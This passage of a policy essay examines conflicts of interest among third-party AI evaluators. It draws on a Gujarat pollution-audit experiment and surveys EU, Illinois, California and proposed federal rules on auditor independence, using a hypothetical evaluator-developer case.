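Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but 59 percent exceeded it in repeat checks. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, although the share of readings within the limits barely changed.

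Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so better auditors don't explain the result.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's old audit scheme had rotation, certification and penalties, and auditors still misreported more than a quarter of their readings. A regulator that had checked only whether those rules existed would have learned little about the audits' accuracy. This is a reason for caution about the Inspector General's favorable review of the NRC's laboratory files, though it doesn't show that the laboratories' advice was similarly biased.

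The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes support each other. With repeat checks alone, for example, plants could still choose their auditors, so auditors would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. There is weaker evidence for paying auditors by accuracy. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when that pay began in the second year, but the timing wasn't randomized.

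The institute already chooses and pays Heron, so their contract has roughly two of the four parts. It lacks repeat checks and a reward for accuracy. The results for audit firms that worked under both systems also suggest that Heron could report honestly to the institute while selling tests to other developers. But the experiment didn't test auditors who were selling other services to the plant they were checking, so it gives no similar reassurance about Heron's contract with Thistle.

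Everyone involved in Gujarat also agreed on what a correct reading was, but there is no such agreement about AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. If an institute paid Heron according to how closely its score matched another evaluator's, the two might only learn to use the same methods.

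The regulator in Gujarat could also penalize plants, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of them. The plants presumably cleaned up because they expected honest reports to lead to penalties, but an AI institute that depends on voluntary access cannot impose any.

Random selection also requires enough qualified evaluators. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year, and any of them could measure smoke from a boiler. If only three evaluators can test a model for hacking ability and all three work for Thistle, choosing one at random achieves little. Thistle could also refuse to give the chosen evaluator access. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

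### Laws on evaluators' independence

Lawmakers have begun to write rules for AI evaluators, but none is as detailed as the NRC's. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, companies that sign the code must have independent external evaluators test their models unless they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that they can't find a qualified evaluator. In a statement on a site run by the Future of Life Institute, the drafters describe the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act.

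The exemption for a failed search resembles the NRC's waiver. The important difference is that the code leaves the search to the company being tested, which may prefer to find nobody, while the NRC looks for alternatives itself and wants good advice.

Illinois has the strictest American law. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on July 6. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a "financial interest" in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, and its report must list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. Developers that violate the law face penalties of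 up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether Heron could audit Thistle. Owning Thistle's shares would surely disqualify Heron, but an audit fee can't, since the Act allows developers to pay one. A separate $2 million testing contract is a less clear case, and probably the most common kind of conflict an evaluator will have. The audits examine whether developers follow their own safety plans and the law's other requirements, so an auditor might never test a model.

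California and New York already had laws on the most advanced models, but these only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. On September 9, California added two laws about the assessors themselves.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes a bill that requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations," which developers don't have to use. These organizations may charge developers market rates but can't depend on them for operations or management, and they must report changes in their funding every year.

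The other law creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the bill would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law instead bars auditors from seeking, discussing or accepting a job with a company while auditing it. It also bars them from auditing a company if any interest or relationship would reasonably seem to impair their independence.

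A rule like that would have removed the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. But an auditor could still start work at the company the day after signing the report. Lawmakers gave up a fixed waiting period, much like the NRC's, for a broader test that is harder to apply. Nobody will know how well it works before 2029.

The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties in Congress. It was introduced on July 23 and referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Commerce Department would license verification organizations under conflict-of-interest rules, and GAO would monitor whether there were enough of them, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) that OpenAI endorsed the plan in September.

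Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) counts the FRONTIER Act, since revised, among three major proposals. None had become law by December 4. Another, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would have no fees to lose, but they could still hope for jobs at those companies.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Must developers use outsiders? | Main rule on independence |
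|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025, voluntary | Signatories must, with two exemptions | Evaluators must be external and independent |
| Illinois Act | Signed, with audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | No financial interest on either side |
| California SB 813 | Signed, with criteria due by 2028 | No | No operational or management dependence on the developer |
| California AB 1405 | Signed, with a register due by 2029 | No | No job talks during the audit |
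| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Yes, every year | Licensed evaluators subject to conflict rules |

### If strict rules drive the experts away

Heron's eight specialists could decline government work and keep their better-paying client. Evaluators are scarce, and many have some tie to the companies, so a rule against every tie would exclude many of the people who know the most. For example, one of the lead outside investigators of an OpenAI incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which took part in the investigation, told Curi that he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials also argue that people from the leading developers are well suited to judging what models can do.

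Business groups have objected to California's register on related grounds. A witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called it "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors, Citizen Portal reported. The Business Software Alliance warned that auditing was still developing and that audits were costly, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimates that running an earlier version of the scheme would also cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year.

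A supporter of the bill, testifying to the same committee as the Chamber's witness, compared AI auditors to financial auditors and said businesses couldn't work without audited financial statements. That is a good argument for having auditors, but financial auditors are usually paid by the companies they check. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator asked Congress in 2002 to make companies change auditors regularly. Congress declined but restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audited. Under a similar rule, Heron would lose its other business with Thistle but keep its business with every other developer.

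Clear demand might also produce more evaluators. The European think tank interface proposed that the EU's code require outside assessments by default and excuse a developer only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. New evaluators could then count on having customers. This is plausible but unproven. Even with a guaranteed customer, the NRC's independent research center lost money after work on Yucca Mountain stopped.

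Another answer is to replace the money evaluators would give up. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that small assessors risk depending on the companies they evaluate, and proposes independent funding, much like Gujarat's central pool. Funding wouldn't give evaluators access to unreleased models, but not every group needs much official access. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but wouldn't threaten Redwood's existence.

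For a single contract, though, the replacement money could be hard to justify. To make up for even a six-month wait, the institute would have to pay Heron about $2.5 million for a $500,000 test. It could instead hire three of the specialists directly for $1.2 million a year, or $400,000 each, and they could test both Cobalt's and Thistle's models.
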